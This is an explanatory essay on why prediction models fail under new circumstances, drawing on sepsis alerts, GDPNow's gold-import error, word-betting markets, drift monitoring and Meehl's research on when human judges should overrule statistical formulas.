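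The model may also have had a weakness that predated Covid. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when restricted to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when restricted to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model may have mostly learned to detect when clinicians were worried. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a similar finding by Agniel's group that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. A model that relies partly on doctors' behavior can fail when they change their habits, even if the disease stays the same.

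### How many models the pandemic harmed

Hospitals have much more reason to write to a journal about a model they switched off than about one that kept working, so published cases probably overstate how often models fail. Surveys can give a better estimate.

The Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. Finextra reports that around 35% of them said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, found that the number of machine-learning applications in use had nonetheless stayed the same or increased.

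The survey counted banks rather than models, so the 65% figure doesn't show how many models coped well. A bank with one bad model out of fifty counted the same as a bank with fifty bad ones. A bank that wasn't checking its models would have had no harm to report. Some harm also takes time to appear, because a lender can't tell whether it misjudged a borrower until the repayments are due. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* recommended more continuous monitoring in place of one-off checks.

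A second weakness of case reports is that they rarely include another model run on the same events. Nobody at Michigan ran a causal model of fever alongside the sepsis alert, so we don't know how that model would have done. The economic forecast described next is unusual because its author published two versions side by side.

### GDPNow and the gold bars

GDPNow is a program at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that estimates US economic growth in the current quarter, before the official figure comes out. It forecasts 13 components of gross domestic product (GDP) from data as they arrive, then combines them. The Atlanta Fed says the estimate is purely mathematical and that its staff don't adjust it using their own judgement.

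On 28 February 2025, GDPNow's forecast for the first quarter fell from growth of 2.3% to a contraction of 1.5%, both at annual rates. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, explains that owners of gold were moving it into the United States ahead of expected tariffs, and GDPNow treated it as an ordinary import. Gold imports had recently been between $1 billion and $4 billion a month, but passed $13 billion in December and reached almost $34 billion in January.

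The way statisticians calculate GDP shows why this was wrong. They add up spending on consumption, investment, government services and exports, then subtract imports, because GDP should include only what the country produces. If a shop imports a television for $500 and sells it for $500, consumption and imports both rise by $500. The two cancel, which is correct, since nobody in the country made the television.

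Moving a gold bar from a vault in London to a vault in New York also involves no production, so it too should leave GDP unchanged. But the bar is subtracted as an import, and because nobody has consumed it, nothing offsets the subtraction unless the accounts record the gold somewhere else. The UK Statistics Authority's *Treatment of Non Monetary Gold in the UK National Accounts* (2023) gives an example of one solution, with 500 of imported gold recorded as +500 under "valuables" and −500 under trade. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) also gets a net effect of zero, by removing such gold from the import and export figures when it calculates GDP (FXStreet, 2026). GDPNow subtracted the gold without making either adjustment.

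The gold was also hard to find in the data. The gold line in the main monthly trade report had not exceeded $4 billion since 2020. Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, traces the missing bars to "finished metal shapes", a category the report includes under industrial supplies. The BEA publishes a second measure that counts them as gold, which averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February. Patrick Higgins, who developed GDPNow, admits he had trouble spotting the surge at first. Outside observers had a clue in Swiss export data, which showed gold shipments to the United States rising from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025.

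Higgins changed the program within a week. From 6 March the Atlanta Fed published two forecasts, the standard one and one that left gold out of trade. It made the gold-adjusted version the standard on 30 April. Higgins had changed the code in the middle of a quarter only once before, during the pandemic.

He also worked out how much the gold could matter. If imports had stayed at $29.1 billion in March, they would have been $22.2 billion a month above their level in the previous quarter. Multiplied by 12, that is about $266 billion a year, or 3.6 percentage points of growth. The actual gap between his two forecasts was a little over half that. GDPNow was implicitly forecasting a smaller effect from gold in March, and it doesn't rely entirely on the monthly trade figures.

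The table compares forecasts with the first official estimate, a contraction of 0.3%. The final figures come from Higgins (2025), *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, and the early March figures come from Calculated Risk (2025).

| Forecast for the first quarter of 2025 | Growth | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GDPNow standard, 6 March | −2.4% | 2.1 |
| Bank of America, 7 March | 1.9% | 2.2 |
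| Goldman Sachs, 6 March | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| GDPNow standard, final | −2.7% | 2.4 |
| GDPNow gold-adjusted, final | −1.5% | 1.2 |

Removing gold imports halved the error of the final GDPNow forecast, and the two versions were otherwise essentially identical. No statistical method could have estimated the right correction from earlier gold surges of this size, because there were none in the model's history. Higgins could make the correction because he knew why GDP subtracts imports.

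The remaining error was about twice the usual error of GDPNow's final forecasts since 2021. Its largest source was inventories, the stocks of goods that firms hold. GDPNow forecast that they would add 0.30 percentage points to growth, but the official estimate was 2.25. Firms had rushed to import ordinary goods as well as gold. The ordinary goods should have been counted in inventories, offsetting the subtraction of imports from GDP, but the published inventory figures didn't fully show them. The BEA used its judgement to adjust for this, and GDPNow could not predict the adjustment. The gold-adjusted model therefore repeated the original mistake on a smaller scale by subtracting imports without fully counting them in inventories.

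Knowing about the gold wasn't enough for an accurate forecast either. Goldman Sachs had identified it by 6 March, but its forecast was still 1.6 points too high. Bank of America's error was slightly larger than that of the widely criticised GDPNow forecast. Forecasters in early March had little data for February and none for March, so the early figures are a weak test of any forecasting method, but they suggest that the standard model looked worse at the time than it turned out to be.

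### A chief executive reads out the bets

Unlike the previous two cases, this one involves someone saying something unexpected. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was finishing a call with investors about its quarterly results. DL News quotes him as saying, "I was a little distracted because I was tracking the prediction market". People were betting in that market on what Coinbase would say on the call. He then recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

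Those words were part of an $84,000 betting market, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). On sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people can buy a contract that pays $1 if a speaker uses a particular word and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents implies roughly a 40% chance that the speaker will use the word.

Someone pricing these contracts could sensibly start from transcripts of earlier calls, and for a word like "Bitcoin" at a cryptocurrency company this probably works well. But the transcripts contain what the speaker said, not which words people had bet on, so a forecaster could not find a link between the list of bets and the speech in them, however many they collected.

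A simple belief-desire model would also have failed to predict that the chief executive would read out a list of unconnected words. A chief executive wants investors to think well of the company and believes that a clear account of the quarter will help, and neither is a reason to read out such a list. To predict it, the model would have to include that he knew about the bets and might find it amusing to settle them.

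Even with those facts, the forecast for a single word would hardly have moved. Suppose that, based on past transcripts, each of five words has an independent 40% chance of being said. A forecaster who knows that the speaker follows the bets estimates a 2% chance that he will read out the whole list. The chance of each word rises from 40% to 41.2%, while the chance of all five rises from 1% to 3%. The speaker's knowledge therefore matters more for the combination than for the separate words. It matters most once he mentions the betting market, because a listener who understands his motives can then expect every word on the list, even though the word frequencies in the transcripts have not changed.

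Unlike weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather, the bets on what he would say became a cause of what he said. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that the predictions themselves, rather than a change of policy, gave the speaker a new reason to act.

### Markets in words

Armstrong's performance is one incident, but these markets have since produced enough data for systematic studies. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used 856 Kalshi contracts on whether particular words would be said in the earnings calls of 50 companies between April and December 2025. They had GPT-5.1 estimate the chance of each word being said, using only information available a week before the call. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

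The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no background text | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.1 with recent news | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.1 with the previous call's transcript | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.1 with news and transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, plus the market price as one more fact | 0.167 |
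| The same, with instructions to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

With no background text, GPT-5.1 did worse than answering 50% every time. The previous transcript helped more than the news did, so companies do repeat themselves and past patterns are useful. The market price was much more accurate than anything the model produced from text. Even when the model was given the price, it did worse than the price alone, so it must have given too much weight to its own reading of the text. The digital twins of particular people similarly stayed too close to the model's general expectations. The blend in the last row beat the market by only 0.001, which is too little to rely on. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better.

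Traders may be better than the model at reasoning about speakers. In *Wanna bet?*, CBS News interviewed a 26-year-old who had left his job to bet on which words speakers would use and was making about $3,000 a week. He once expected the White House press secretary to mention Thanksgiving in connection with the government shutdown, based on what he thought the press secretary believed and would find useful to say. He was wrong and lost $700.

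Other traders have better information. NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026) reports that President Trump's teleprompter operator had profited from bets on which words the president would use. Someone with access to the script does not need past speeches or a theory of the speaker to predict the words. Delvecchio (2026), in a student thesis on more than 2,000 settled word contracts, found that unusually large trades predicted the outcome even after accounting for the price. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 41.6 million Kalshi trades of all kinds, reports more signs of informed trading in markets that depend on a single name than in broad ones. Some of the market's lead over GPT-5.1 may therefore come from people who had seen the speech, and a forecaster without that access could not match that part of the lead by reasoning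 better.

There is also evidence that the markets influence speakers more widely. *How Prediction Markets Affect Political Speech*, a 2026 preprint, compared remarks by Trump with press conferences by the chair of the Federal Reserve. After a market opened on a word, Trump became significantly more likely to use it over the following days, and the effect was larger when people traded more. There was no comparable effect at the Federal Reserve, where speakers are more accountable for their wording. These results are consistent with some speakers responding to the bets, but an exchange has good reason to list words that are about to become topical, and topical words attract more trading, so part of the correlation could arise without any influence on the speaker. The preprint recommends more direct research on the mechanism.

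Kim and colleagues did not examine such feedback. Their scores measure how well people and models predicted words in 2025, and may not hold if more speakers start watching the prices. Regulators share this concern. In November 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered Kalshi to stop offering bets on Trump's remarks because the bets might be easy to manipulate, according to The Daily Beast's *Kalshi Suspends Betting on Trump’s Remarks*. Kalshi's chief executive complied but objected (Washenko, 2026, *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches*).

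### Noticing that a model has stopped working

Failures are easy to notice when someone announces what he is doing, as Armstrong did, or when a famous forecast falls by almost four points. Most failures are less obvious, so organisations monitor their models. They can track a model's inputs, outputs and error rate.

A prediction system's outputs are the easiest part to monitor because nobody has to wait for the actual outcomes. Wong and colleagues published weekly figures that can be used to calculate when a simple monitor would have detected the change in sepsis alerts. In the eight weeks before the first Covid case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week after the first case, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts.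 A single hospital's figures would be noisier than this average across 24 hospitals, and it's easy to choose a good rule in hindsight.

That flag would not have shown that the model was failing. There were 911 alerts a day that week, which was normal, and the share rose only because the hospitals were emptying. A monitor like this can detect a change in circumstances, but someone still has to find out whether the change matters.

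Monitoring inputs works only if someone watches the right ones. A monitor on the trade report's gold line would have missed the bars under "finished metal shapes". Finlayson and colleagues recommend that staff report changes in equipment, software and working practices, which can alter the data without any change in patients. In one case in their supplement, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when a hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements differently. Adjusting the inputs fixed the problem. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest running a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its output.

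Counting errors is the most direct check, but it is slow when the outcome arrives late or the event is rare. If 20% of a hospital's alerts are normally correct and the figure drops to 11%, about 180 alerts are enough for the drop to exceed three standard deviations. The 24 hospitals averaged about 40 alerts each per day, so this would take less than a week if staff knew at once which alerts were right. If a manager has twelve employees, each with a 0.25% chance of resigning in a given week, and that chance doubled, the extra resignations would take nearly six years to exceed the same threshold.

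Acting on a forecast can also distort the count of false alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert will look false even though it was useful.

Gradual change is harder to notice than a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. A nurse who sees a few patients a day would probably not notice the difference. A retrained model still needs local checks. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of Epic's model in 227,091 hospital stays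 and found that it produced many false alarms and that its performance varied a lot between institutions.

### Why a model can be confident far from its data

A system can check each new case individually, rather than monitor a whole stream of cases, and decline to answer if the case looks too unfamiliar. The obvious measure of unfamiliarity is low model confidence, but confidence often stays high on strange cases.

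Suppose a simple model learns from patients with temperatures between 36°C and 40°C that the logarithm of the odds of sepsis is 2 × (temperature − 39). The probability of sepsis is then 50% at 39°C and 88% at 40°C. If a faulty thermometer reads 45°C, the logarithm is 12 and the probability is 99.999%. The model gives this reading a higher probability than any in its data, because the formula depends only on how far the temperature is above or below 39°C, not on how many patients had similar temperatures.

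Many neural networks have the same problem. If a network uses only multiplication, addition and cut-offs at zero, its scores eventually change at a constant rate along any straight path away from the data. Unless another score changes at the same rate as the highest, the highest score's lead keeps growing and the network's confidence approaches 100%. Real inputs may never be that far from the data, and predictions from the networks Katie Kang's group studied tended to move towards an average answer instead. A user can't assume either behaviour without testing for it. A classifier must also divide 100% among the categories it has, so one with only the categories "sepsis" and "no sepsis" can't output "a new virus".

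An out-of-distribution detector therefore often measures how far a case is from the nearest training cases instead of using the model's confidence. In Pizzochero and Ratti's breast cancer test, the wrong answers at the second hospital had a median distance of 0.19, so a system that rejected everything beyond that distance would still have accepted half of them. A stricter limit would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

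Rare events make the trade-off worse. A detector might catch 95% of new cases and wrongly flag 5% of ordinary ones. If one case in a thousand is new, it will flag 95 new cases and 4,995 ordinary ones out of 100,000, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be right. Staff may start to ignore it, as staff at one large health system did with most sepsis alerts, acknowledging only 13% in 2023.

Measuring distance from past data also can't detect a change in mechanism when the inputs look familiar. A Covid patient with a temperature of 39°C and a fast pulse could closely resemble hundreds of earlier patients who had bacterial sepsis. Similarly, a detector that compared the text available before Coinbase's call with the text before earlier calls might have flagged nothing unusual, because what had changed was that Armstrong was following the bets.

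## When people overrule the formula

A trader who knew that Brian Armstrong was following the bets had good reason to overrule a forecast based on his earlier calls. Patrick Higgins halved GDPNow's error by excluding the gold. People remember such cases because the person who understood the cause was right. To find out whether people who claim to understand a cause usually predict better, researchers also have to count the times those people were wrong.

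Psychologists have compared clinical and statistical prediction for almost a century. In clinical prediction, a person studies the information about a case and makes a judgement, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines the information. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, set out the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

Formulas and human judges differ in how they combine information, so a formula can use human impressions as inputs. In 1941 Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by scoring them on a 30-item scale. One item was whether a psychiatrist thought the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the scale correctly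 predicted 90% of the remissions, while the hospital's psychiatrists correctly predicted 52%.

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula for predicting who will go to the cinema. The formula gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so anyone would abandon the 84% estimate.

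Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a rare, known fact makes a normally reliable formula plainly wrong. The filmgoing formula leaves out broken legs because too few filmgoers have one for a statistician to include them. Grove and Meehl accept that such facts matter, since many different ones can add up even if each is rare. If 50 unrelated facts each apply to 0.2% of people, about 10% of people have at least one.

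They give two reasons why overruling the formula is safe here. Anyone can see the hip cast, so its presence is almost certain. Its effect on walking is almost certain too, and people know that effect from experience unrelated to cinemas. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl answered that people should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. According to Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

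Most reasons for overruling a formula are much weaker evidence than a hip cast. In the earlier example, the colleague has only a 73% chance of resigning that week even if she has a good offer. If her manager hears a rumour of an offer, predicting that she will resign that week is the better guess only if the manager is more than about 68% sure that the rumour is true. Even that calculation depends on the 73% figure, which no real manager would know.

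Weaker evidence can still be worth acting on. Seeing the colleague in a suit raised her chance of resigning to about 8%, which is too low to predict a resignation but may still be high enough to justify preparing for one. If an unexpected resignation costs the firm 30 times as much as preparing, and preparing avoids that cost, the manager should prepare whenever the chance is above about 3%. Much of the argument about overrides concerns yes-or-no predictions, where a person has to accept the formula's answer or reject it completely. A forecaster who gives probabilities can adjust the formula's estimate without rejecting it.

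Once the colleague has said "I have resigned", the manager has a broken-leg case and should overrule any formula that still predicts the colleague will attend future meetings.

### What 136 studies found

Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 studies, and by Grove and Meehl's account the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. Their own review covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including predictions of diagnoses, parole violations, success in training and bankruptcies. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies (47%), the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8 (6%). "About equal" allowed for quite large differences, so a formula that was right 59% of the time would have counted as equal to a clinician who was right 50% of the time.

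In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the review, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. A later review by another group, which Recht summarises, compared 48 predictions and found that statistics did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

The clinicians usually had all the information that went into the formula, and more. The formula did not have extra information in any study. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' experience and training also made little difference.

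*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a typical case from Pennsylvania, where parole interviewers met prisoners and rated their prospects. About a quarter of the prisoners whom the board released failed on parole within a year, and the interviewers' ratings hardly predicted which ones would, with no correlation above 0.06. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The formula also predicted poorly, but the interviewers knew all three facts and would have done better to rely on them.

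Dawes and colleagues also found a few exceptions in medicine. In one, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted the course of critical illness better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The specialist may have noticed something at the bedside that the system did not include. A later version of the system predicted survival better than doctors did. Supporters of statistical prediction expect this outcome in such cases, because statisticians can add the doctors' useful observations to the formula. This works for observations that recur often enough for statisticians to estimate how much they matter.

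### What the totals imply about overrides

Grove and Meehl use these results to argue that most overrides are mistakes. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80 of them. They score the same on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the clinician were right on 12 of the 20 and the formula on 8, the clinician would be more accurate overall. Clinicians are generally no more accurate than formulas, so they can't be right on more than about half of the disagreements.

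The arithmetic is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion for the 64 studies in which clinicians and the formula did about equally well. In those studies, clinicians who disagreed with the formula were right about as often as they were wrong.

Grove and Meehl point out that a total can also hide some good overrides. Suppose that in 5 of the 20 disagreements the clinician suspects a broken leg, and is right in 4 of them. In the other 15, the clinician has only weighed the same facts differently, and is right in 5. The clinician is then right on 9 of the 20 and the formula on 11. But if the clinician had overruled the formula only for the suspected broken legs, the combination would have been right on 14. Clinicians who learned from such a study never to overrule a formula would lose the overrides that improve on it. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this possibility.

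Research suggests that seemingly harmless differences in how experts and the formula weight the facts are a large part of the problem. Psychologists have split experts' judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition, and random variation. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted sum was related to what happened. In these studies, the experts' intuition added nothing to the facts available to both them and the formula. That result doesn't cover facts the formula lacked, such as a leg in a cast.

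### Why people see too many broken legs

People are almost always right to overrule a formula because of a fact like a hip cast. But they also overrule formulas because of facts that only seem as decisive, partly because explaining an event is much easier than predicting it.

Suppose 150 of a firm's 1,000 employees leave in a year, and 60 of them had quarrelled with their boss. A manager who talks to the leavers will hear about a quarrel in two conversations out of five and may conclude that quarrels make people leave. But 240 of the 850 people who stayed had also quarrelled with their boss, and nobody interviewed them. Of the 300 who quarrelled, 20% left, compared with 15% of all employees. A quarrel is therefore a reason to slightly raise the estimated chance that someone will leave, but a very poor reason to predict that they will. Dawes and colleagues point out that someone looking back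 from an outcome can nearly always find a plausible cause, and won't notice how often the same cause was followed by something else.

People also make exceptions to a formula for facts that are not unusual. Robyn Dawes tested this while serving on a committee that admitted psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants whose grades and test scores passed a cut-off, but he secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength that the scores missed. The committee rated none of these applicants high enough to have any chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. To anyone who looked at one of these applications alone, an override based on its special strength would have seemed justified.

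Experts seldom find out how their overrides turned out. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check years later whether a prognosis was right, and keep records of the results. Without records, people tend to remember the times they beat the formula. Grove and Meehl add that a clinician who accepts the research may still expect to be an exception. If only one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula in published comparisons, anyone who claims to be one of them needs a track record to support the claim.

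People still overrule a formula when they are shown its answer. In an experiment by Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen, participants had to pick past winners of baseball's most valuable player award. The researchers told them that choosing the player whose team finished higher would give the right answer to 14 of the 20 questions, or 70%. Both the baseball experts and the novices averaged fewer than 14 correct answers. The experts were more likely to remember who had won, but they did worse than the novices, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues caution that few such experiments existed at the time.

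A fixed blend of the person's forecast and the formula's may work better than an override. Blattberg and Hoch, who studied business forecasts in 1990, recommended weighting the model's and the manager's forecasts equally, because managers had information that the models lacked. The manager still contributes that information but never has to decide which cases are special. However, the blend does worse than an override when the leg really is broken. If the formula gives the man in the hip cast an 84% chance of going to the cinema and the person gives him 0%, the blend still gives him 42%.

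### Whether the contest favours the formula

Recht objects that Meehl's rules nearly guarantee the result. The questions have a short list of possible answers, the data must be machine-readable, and researchers score predictions by their average success.

In his proof, Recht sorts people into groups with identical data. Suppose 100 employees have identical records and 30 of them leave. Under the Brier score, the best single forecast to give all of them is a 30% chance of leaving, which scores 0.21. More generally, for any group and any way of scoring individual predictions, the best forecast depends only on the share of the group with each outcome. Counting outcomes among similar people in the past gives a good estimate of that share, provided the future resembles the past. A clinician can at best match the resulting forecast. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the way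 predictions are scored determines which method is best.

The proof shows less than it seems to about broken legs, because it requires everyone with the same data to make the same forecast. It rules out good overrides by barring facts outside the record, not by averaging the scores. A manager who somehow knew which 30 of the 100 employees would leave could still get a perfect average score of 0. In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had facts outside the record and still didn't beat the formula, so their failure isn't just a matter of definition.

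Recht's objection is stronger when applied to new events. Researchers can calculate a success rate only if they have many cases with known outcomes and a formula fitted to earlier ones, so they study events that recur, such as parole violations and bankruptcies. The 136 studies are excellent evidence about routine prediction, but they contain little information about what to do when something happens for the first time.

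Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, whereas medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues had already answered a version of this complaint, arguing that people can update a formula with new results and that its users are more likely than a clinician to receive those results systematically. This is a good answer for the months after a change, but on the first day there are no new results with which to update the formula.

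Recht writes that if new cases are completely unlike past experience, the clinician and the statistician are both stuck. This seems too pessimistic. New cases are rarely unlike past experience in every respect, and someone who knows how a familiar cause works can sometimes apply it to a situation that no table covers. The professor may be the first person in the sociologist's data to break a leg, but people already know how a broken leg limits someone. Finding out whether people can do this reliably when the cause is less obvious requires looking at cases where they overruled the formula.

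### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The most careful test of overrides comes from bail hearings in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail. An algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges often overrule it in both directions. They have information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant behaves in the courtroom.

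Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being lenient. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest risk scores. If 60 people are on both lists, the comparison depends on whether the 10 whom only the judge released behaved better than the 10 whom only the algorithm would have released.

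The second 10 were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. Dawes and colleagues had mentioned a similar gap in the Pennsylvania study, where interviewers might have been good at picking which prisoners to keep inside. Angelova and colleagues could fill the gap in their own data because the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They followed the trend from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant below a given risk score went free.

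Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, even after accounting for the chance that some judges would look good through luck.

The successful judges had similar backgrounds, politics and years of experience to the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who were similar in the recorded data. So their success probably came from how they used information that the algorithm did not have.

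To check this, the team built a statistical model that used only the recorded facts to predict whom the judges would release. The successful judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever they added to the record was useful. The other judges did worse than theirs and would have improved by following their own usual pattern more closely. This fits the earlier finding that experts' departures from a simple weighted sum were mostly noise.

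The unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants whose recorded risk was low.

In a survey, the unsuccessful judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail. The successful ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. Those factors directly affect whether a person can keep a court date, and an addiction or a lack of money could affect anyone in much the same way. This suggests the better judges were reasoning about causes, but a survey of what they consider important is weak evidence of how they think.

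Angelova and colleagues also summarise studies of overrides in other fields, with mixed results. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Many doctors who departed from guidelines on irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about their own medicines, possibly because they know more. An algorithm's prediction helped radiologists make correct decisions, on average, only when they also received information about the patient's circumstances.

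The bail study supplies something like the test that Grove and Meehl wanted, and it found that good overrides exist but most people don't make them. Bail is still a routine decision, with thousands of defendants and the same two kinds of misconduct each time, so a judge's success there doesn't show how well that judge would predict behaviour during, say, a pandemic that closed the courts.

### Forecasting a pandemic year

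Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation and published it in 2023 as *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change*. During the Covid pandemic, teams of social scientists forecast monthly values over a year for measures of American society such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts. The organisers gave them past data for each measure. The first tournament had 86 teams, and a second one six months later had 120, which could use newer data.

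On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as predicting that a measure would stay at its latest value or return to its past average. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of a sample of the general public. They studied the causes of these changes, so the result is discouraging for anyone who trusts causal explanations of society.

Failing to beat a simple forecast doesn't show that nobody could have predicted how people would respond to the pandemic. The event was new, but the outcomes were averages over large populations, which often move slowly even when individual lives change a lot. If a measure hardly moves, "same as last month" is very hard to beat. A causal model could also get the direction of several effects right and still fail, because the forecast depends on their combined size. For instance, lockdowns might have made people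 lonely while government payments eased their money worries.

Scientists with expertise in the measure they were forecasting were more accurate, as were teams from several disciplines and teams that used simple models and past data. Expertise seems to have helped most when it was combined with past data, which is similar to what the bail study found.

### AI systems in forecasting contests

In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In these contests, people and programs forecast the same questions about current events. The system's win over experienced human forecasters makes Meehl's division between person and formula harder to apply. A language model is a mechanical procedure, but it can take account of a news report about a broken leg even if nobody has added a variable for that.

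The win doesn't show that AI systems are better at predicting unprecedented events, because the ranking depends on the total score across all questions. If a program gains 2 points on its rival on each of 47 routine questions and loses 15 on each of three questions about unprecedented events, it still finishes 49 points ahead. There seems to be no published breakdown of the Cup's scores by type of question, so nobody can yet say which type the winner was good at.

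Recording the base rate for each question before the contest, then scoring the forecasts that departed furthest from it, would show whether an AI system's overrides are more like those of the successful judges or the unsuccessful ones. The best available hint is discouraging, though it comes from an older model. In the earnings-call study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1's revisions made the market's forecasts slightly worse.

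### When a causal story has earned an override

People can justify overruling a formula with a good record of past overrides. Meehl ended his 1954 book by demanding that when a clinician claims a case is different, somebody find out how often the clinician has been right when making that claim. The record has to cover only overrides, since a judge may be good in general and still do harm whenever she disagrees with the algorithm. It also has to include overrides that failed, so people should write each one down before they know the outcome.

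If a manager's overrides are right 70% of the time, it would take about 25 of them to distinguish that rate from coin-tossing by two standard deviations. A manager who overrules the formula once a year would need about 25 years to build that record. Nobody has a record of overrides for a kind of event that has never happened.

The alternative is to rely on a cause whose effect is known from other cases. The manager needs to have seen the fact directly or heard about it from someone who did, and it must have the same effect on nearly everyone. She should also check that the formula doesn't already include it under another name, and that it isn't equally common among people whose behavior the formula predicted correctly. A signed contract with another employer passes all these tests. A quarrel, a change of mood or a theory about what the colleague "really" wants does not, though any of them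 may be a reason to ask her how things are.

Even a justified override should change only the predictions that the fact affects. The professor's broken leg is a good reason not to expect him at the cinema on Friday, but it doesn't justify changing a forecast of how he will vote.
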